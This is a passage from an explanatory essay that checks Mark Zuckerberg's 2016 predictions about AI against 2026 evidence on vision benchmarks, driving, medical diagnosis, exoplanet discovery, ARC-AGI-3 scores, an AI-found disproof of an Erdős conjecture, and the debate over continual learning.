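The same models score far below people on other tests. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presented 85 visual problems in 17 tasks, such as counting separate shapes. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 10.6 percent. Claude Fable 5, whose near-human score on BabyVision was reported by ProPakistani the same month, solved 3.5 percent. On reading analogue clocks, the top model scored 50.6 percent and people about 90, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*.

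The broadest comparison is by Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, who tested six leading models in September on 55 sets of problems. They took the human scores from earlier publications, so different people did the different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model on most of them:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
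| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial problems in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial problems in three dimensions or several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Recognising what an image shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |

In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in *HumanSightBench* that GPT-6 Astra solved only 27.5 percent of their counting questions, even though they credited a model if any of three attempts was right. Its overall score was 65.6 percent. The difference from the table is at least partly due to how Su and colleagues chose their 2,876 questions. They kept a question only if three people all answered it correctly, and then removed questions that models had already mastered. The result shows that AI still fails many questions that people find easy, but it doesn't measure how often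 a model would miscount in ordinary use.

On this evidence, the forecast was wrong about vision as a whole, and the April version was more clearly wrong than the December one. Zuckerberg did better on "understanding media". BigDATAwire reported that on the April 2016 call he estimated Facebook's systems would need five or ten years to "deeply understand" what people post. Models can now describe a photo or summarise an article in detail. They are further behind on video. The best model that Rasheed and colleagues tested scored 75.6 on video understanding, compared with 82.6 for people.

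### Touch and language

Touch has no widely accepted equivalent of word error rate, so there is no fair way to say whether machines have overtaken people. Machines and people can be compared on narrow tasks, such as identifying materials by texture. In 2012, four years before the note, Jeremy Fishel and Gerald Loeb built a robot finger that did this for 117 materials with about 95 percent accuracy. But people also use touch to find keys in a bag, judge whether fruit is ripe and notice that a glass is slipping. A fair test would have to cover such tasks, and its designers would have to decide whether the machine needs a hand.

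There are plenty of tests for language, but the result depends on what the judges see. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software had matched professional translators on Chinese news translated into English. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the same machine output with human translations. The translators had no clear preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they read whole documents. Software that translates each sentence separately can use different words for the same thing, which only a reader of the full text will notice.

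LLMs can use the whole document as context, so this weakness matters less now. We can't tell from the 2018 dispute how LLMs compare with a good professional translator, particularly on literary or legal texts, or in languages with little training data. The forecast has stronger support for reading, where GPT-6 Astra matches people on printed text and outperforms them on documents and charts.

### Driving

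On driving, Zuckerberg's cautious wording in the December note was more accurate than his January essay, in which he wrote that AI already drove better than people. Two weeks before the essay, California published a report in which Google disclosed that its test drivers had taken control of its self-driving cars 341 times in about 424,000 miles.

Google's self-driving project became a separate company, Waymo, six days before the note came out. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities, and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. The difference is too large to dismiss, though the exact percentage is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and the company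 was assessing its own product.

The cars still make mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The taxis also operate only in areas the company has prepared for, so their record doesn't show that AI can drive anywhere a person can.

Safer driving also doesn't require better eyesight in Zuckerberg's sense. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8 on questions about driving scenes, while people scored 88.1. Waymo's specialised system has cameras and laser and radar sensors, can look in every direction at once, and never drives drunk or tired. The note was right that AI was close to driving cars, although self-driving cars took years longer to reach ordinary passengers than many in the industry promised in 2016.

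### Diagnosing and curing

Curing diseases, which the note mentions, is much harder than diagnosing them, which the essay mentions.

Pattern recognition is well suited to diagnosis from images. A year after the essay, Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford reported that a neural network had matched 21 dermatologists at identifying skin cancer in photos, one of Zuckerberg's examples. The result supports the claim that AI can do as well as specialists on a limited task, but he had written "better than people" about diagnosis in general.

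Results still vary greatly with the type of image. In the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on medical image understanding, compared with a published human score of 45.5. On microscopy and pathology it scored 23.8, compared with 82.0 for people. The models could often locate a cell nucleus in a tissue sample but could not identify its type.

A high score on images is also weaker evidence than a trial with patients. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not increase false alarms. The trial shows that AI can improve radiologists' work, but it can't show that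 the software diagnoses better than they do because it did not test AI alone.

AI has also begun to contribute to treatments. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short.

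Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has advanced further. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. The chemists who developed it relied on software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI designed it. Neither drug is a cure, because rentosertib is meant to slow or partly reverse the damage, and psoriasis is a chronic condition that usually needs continued treatment. Of the four uses in the note, curing diseases is the one where AI has achieved the least.

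### Planets

Zuckerberg's claim about planets came true within a year of the note. In December 2017 Christopher Shallue, an engineer at Google, and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg announced that a neural network had helped them find Kepler-90i, the eighth known planet around its star.

Shallue and Vanderburg used the supervised learning that Zuckerberg had described. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, but a second star or a fault in the instrument can cause a similar dip. They trained their network on about 15,000 signals from the Kepler space telescope that people had already classified. They then searched the data from 670 stars for weaker signals, and checked the most promising ones further before announcing a planet.

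A later neural network, NASA's ExoMiner, helped researchers confirm 301 planets at once in 2021. Earlier software had already picked out their signals as possible planets, and ExoMiner separated the real ones from false alarms more consistently than before. Software is now better than people at sorting through so many signals, but astronomers still decide what evidence is enough to call one a planet.

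## Can AI now learn new skills and carry ideas from one field to another?

AI can now learn new skills and carry ideas from one field to another within a single task, but it rarely keeps what it learns. In 2026 one model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, and another used methods from number theory to settle an 80-year-old question in geometry, but neither model changed as a result.

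At the end of his note, Zuckerberg treats learning new skills and moving ideas between fields as a single problem. Researchers distinguish transfer between fields from two ways of learning a skill. In-context learning means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the input, while the model's parameters (the values set during training) stay fixed. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones.

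### One appliance, three abilities

Suppose someone gives an agent the manual for an unfamiliar bread oven and asks it to write a program to control the oven. From training, the agent can read English, write Python and send messages over a network. It also knows from code for many other devices that it should connect, send a command and check the reply, and applying this to the oven is transfer.

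The manual contains information that was not in the training data, such as the maker's own commands and the rule that 220 degrees is written as "2200". The agent can use this information immediately because the manual is part of the input it uses to work out each step, which is called in-context learning. The agent also learns in context when its first program fails and it finds by experiment that the oven does not respond to commands for ten seconds after waking, a delay that is not in the manual.

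The model loses the input when the session ends. It would make the same mistake tomorrow unless it had saved the program and a note about the delay in a file. Even then, the file would contain only what the model wrote down, and it would help only if the model opened it in a later session.

To change the model itself, a developer would have to retrain it, perhaps on records of many sessions with different ovens. The next version might expect a delay even in an oven whose manual does not mention one. Retraining can also damage older skills that depend on the same parameters, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent capable of continual learning would update itself as it worked without damaging those skills.

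### How prediction produced broad skills

LLMs get most of their general knowledge from an exercise that needs no human labels. The training program takes a passage of text, hides what comes next and has the network give a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to word fragments called tokens). The text supplies the right answer, and the program calculates a penalty:

Penalty = −ln(probability the network gave to the actual next word)

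If the network gave the right word a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39, and if it gave 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. As in supervised learning, the program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Different skills help a network predict different texts. Knowing two languages helps it predict the end of a translation, and keeping track of a calculation helps it predict the result. Because the network uses the same parameters for every text, training favours whatever is useful across many of them. Many texts also set up a pattern and then continue it, as when a textbook defines a term and later uses it. Training on such texts rewards the network for picking up the pattern from what it has just processed. In-context learning probably arises this way, though researchers still debate the details.

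The design that made this practical on a huge scale appeared six months after the note. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, a network that calculates how much each word in a passage should influence the processing of the others. Unlike the leading earlier designs, which went through the words in order, it handles them all at once during training, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

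In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions and add two-digit numbers. In one test, Tom Brown and colleagues gave it an invented word, "farduddle", and explained that to do a farduddle means to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 then used the word in a sensible sentence.

This is close to the unsupervised learning that the January essay had hoped for. Facebook's researchers were already working on prediction with pictures in 2016, when they gave a network four frames of video and had it generate the next two, according to Scientific American's *When Will Computers Have Common Sense?*. The main difference is that Zuckerberg's imaginary child learned by handling and dropping the book, whereas GPT-3 only processed text. Trial and error became important later, when companies used reinforcement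 learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

### Did specialised systems mean that general ones were far off?

Zuckerberg was right that speech recognisers were narrow, but it doesn't follow that general systems were "further off" than they might seem. The recognisers were narrow partly because engineers had trained them on narrow data. In 2022 OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, and it could transcribe many kinds of speech without separate training for each. LLMs also did not develop out of the specialised systems of 2016. They required training one network on very broad data, and the weaknesses of speech recognisers gave little indication of how soon that would happen. GPT-3 came out less than four years after the note.

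The January essay's claim that computing power alone would not suffice has held up better. The strongest evidence for scale is GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2, released the year before, but more than 100 times as many parameters. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a test of reasoning, says LLMs kept improving in this period through more data and computing power, with no further changes in architecture.

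The same paper gives evidence against relying on scale. People take about 30 seconds to solve each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a visual test from 2019. In March 2026 the latest LLMs still did poorly on it if they had to answer without reasoning first. Scores rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models worked through a problem step by step before answering, an approach that grew out of a prompting technique from 2022. This approach uses more computing power, but someone first had to find a way to use that power productively.

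Better data mattered too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3, so the proportions may differ for models of commercial size.

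More chips would therefore not have been enough without better designs, data and methods of reasoning. But these improvements were mostly engineering, and none required solving what Zuckerberg had called perhaps the most important problem of the millennium.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether AI can learn something new. Its 135 games are played on a grid of coloured cells, and the player must work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered it for the test only if at least two finished it. When the Foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that every game was solved by some of the people who tried it.

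The score depends on the number of moves as well as on success. For each level that the AI completes, the basic formula is:

Level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

An AI that takes 100 moves where a fairly good human player takes 10 scores 1 percent, and one that takes 20 scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more. These are scores on the private games used to test commercial models:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
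|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the July score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and ARC Prize reported the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's lower figure for the same model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

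In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write during a game, while the adapted set-up preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses it when it becomes too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The settings give the model no information about how the games work, so it seems fair to credit the higher scores to in-context learning. The gap between the columns also suggests how much lower a model scores when it has to rely on its own notes.

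GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. But the best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game, and people can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Foundation suspects that companies had trained models on many puzzles like those in its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. The Foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of other unfamiliar games. The scores would then be weaker evidence that the model can handle new situations in general, although people also get better at new games by playing many others.

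The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, was impressed by the September result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### From number theory to geometry

The clearest evidence on transfer concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A suitably scaled square grid gives roughly n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements give at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

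The proof did use methods from another branch of mathematics, algebraic number theory. Each point of Erdős's grid can be written as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a series of ever larger number systems, which contain many more numbers of size exactly 1, and mapped their numbers back to points on the plane. It used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory, to show that suitable systems exist.

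It is less clear how big a leap this was. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already used these towers to pack spheres and construct codes. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. To find it, a person would have needed to try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect larger number systems to help and know the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

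Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He guessed that this proof needs fairly few hints, starting with "look for a counterexample". But he also expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easy in hindsight.

Geometry and number theory are not the "completely different" fields that Zuckerberg's wording requires. Still, specialists had missed this connection for decades, and OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. This is much more transfer than anyone could get from a machine in 2016. Mathematicians have since used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

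### Freelance work

Results on paid work are improving quickly but are much further from perfect. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

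Astra had completed nearly every unfamiliar game with the adapted set-up, so learning rules quickly is clearly not enough for most of these projects. The index can't separate what an agent learned in training from what it learned from the client's instructions. It also doesn't test whether an agent would do its tenth project for a client better than its first.

### The case that lasting learning is missing

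The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this last ability is what makes people useful at work. In his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that people improve at a job by examining their failures and making many small corrections. He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once and then write instructions for the next, who has never played. In his view, the instructions could never be good enough to teach someone to play. The bread oven's saved file has the same weakness, since it can record a ten-second delay but not everything an experienced technician learns about ovens.

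Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the long run. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far too complex for any training set or simulator to cover, so agents must keep learning from their own experience.

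Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method he helped develop. The method repeatedly resets a few little-used parts of a network to random values. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in Nature that this keeps a network able to learn new things. That is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knows.

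Yann LeCun mainly objects to text as a source of knowledge. He left Meta after 2025 to start a company that builds systems to model the physical world and remember what they learn. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots could answer questions about this by the following year, so he underestimated what text contains, but his point about memory doesn't depend on that example.

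One reply to all three is that a model with a good enough memory may not need to change its parameters. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for tasks as long as a game. They don't show it works for a job that takes months to learn, because nothing has to carry over from one game to the next, and condensing a long history loses detail.

Other researchers do change the parameters during use. In test-time training, a program trains the model further on a puzzle's few examples just before answering. This raised the top score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5 percent in a 2024 competition. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in results published on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a broader category that includes such training. Programs that train this way usually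 discard the changes after each puzzle, so the model does not build up skills as a person would.

### Building without understanding

The history of LLMs counts against Zuckerberg's claim that nobody could build a general learner without first understanding how learning works. GPT-3's engineers knew how the training procedure worked because they had written it, but they had no theory that predicted which skills it would produce, so they trained the model and then tested what it could do. Evolution is an older counterexample, since it produced human brains without any understanding of how learning works.

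The theory is still incomplete. Marcus complained that scientists know little about how Astra works, which is partly because companies keep details secret. But access to a model's reasoning doesn't always help. Alon and colleagues had some of the OpenAI model's written working but could not tell why it had used a slightly more awkward type of tower than it needed.

There are two ways to defend Zuckerberg's claim. One is to take "understand" to mean only having a method that works. In that sense engineers did come to understand a good deal about general learning, but the claim becomes almost trivial. The other is to say that a general learner must also keep what it learns. Nobody has clearly built one that does, so the claim remains untested, but it would still need an argument, because people have already built so much without the theory.

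The Transformer might also count as the "fundamental breakthrough" that his note allowed for, since it was a major advance in network design. But GPT-3, which is a Transformer, learned from its errors in much the same way as Jarvis's face-recognition software.

### How Zuckerberg's view changed

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. He told The Verge that he had no short definition of it, but that its breadth was what mattered. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, was "now in sight". His August 2026 essay, discussed in CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026), predicts that people will be able to use it "in the next few years". In 2016 he had not given a date even for general AI.

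He had sounded less confident that July, when he told employees that agent development "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since a company can have a slow few months in a fast-moving field. But Meta expected to spend at least $125 billion on equipment and buildings that year, which gave him a strong reason to sound optimistic in public. He told employees to expect more substantial benefits from the spending within three to six months. Shopping agents, which he had singled out to investors in January, had not yet appeared on Facebook or Instagram.
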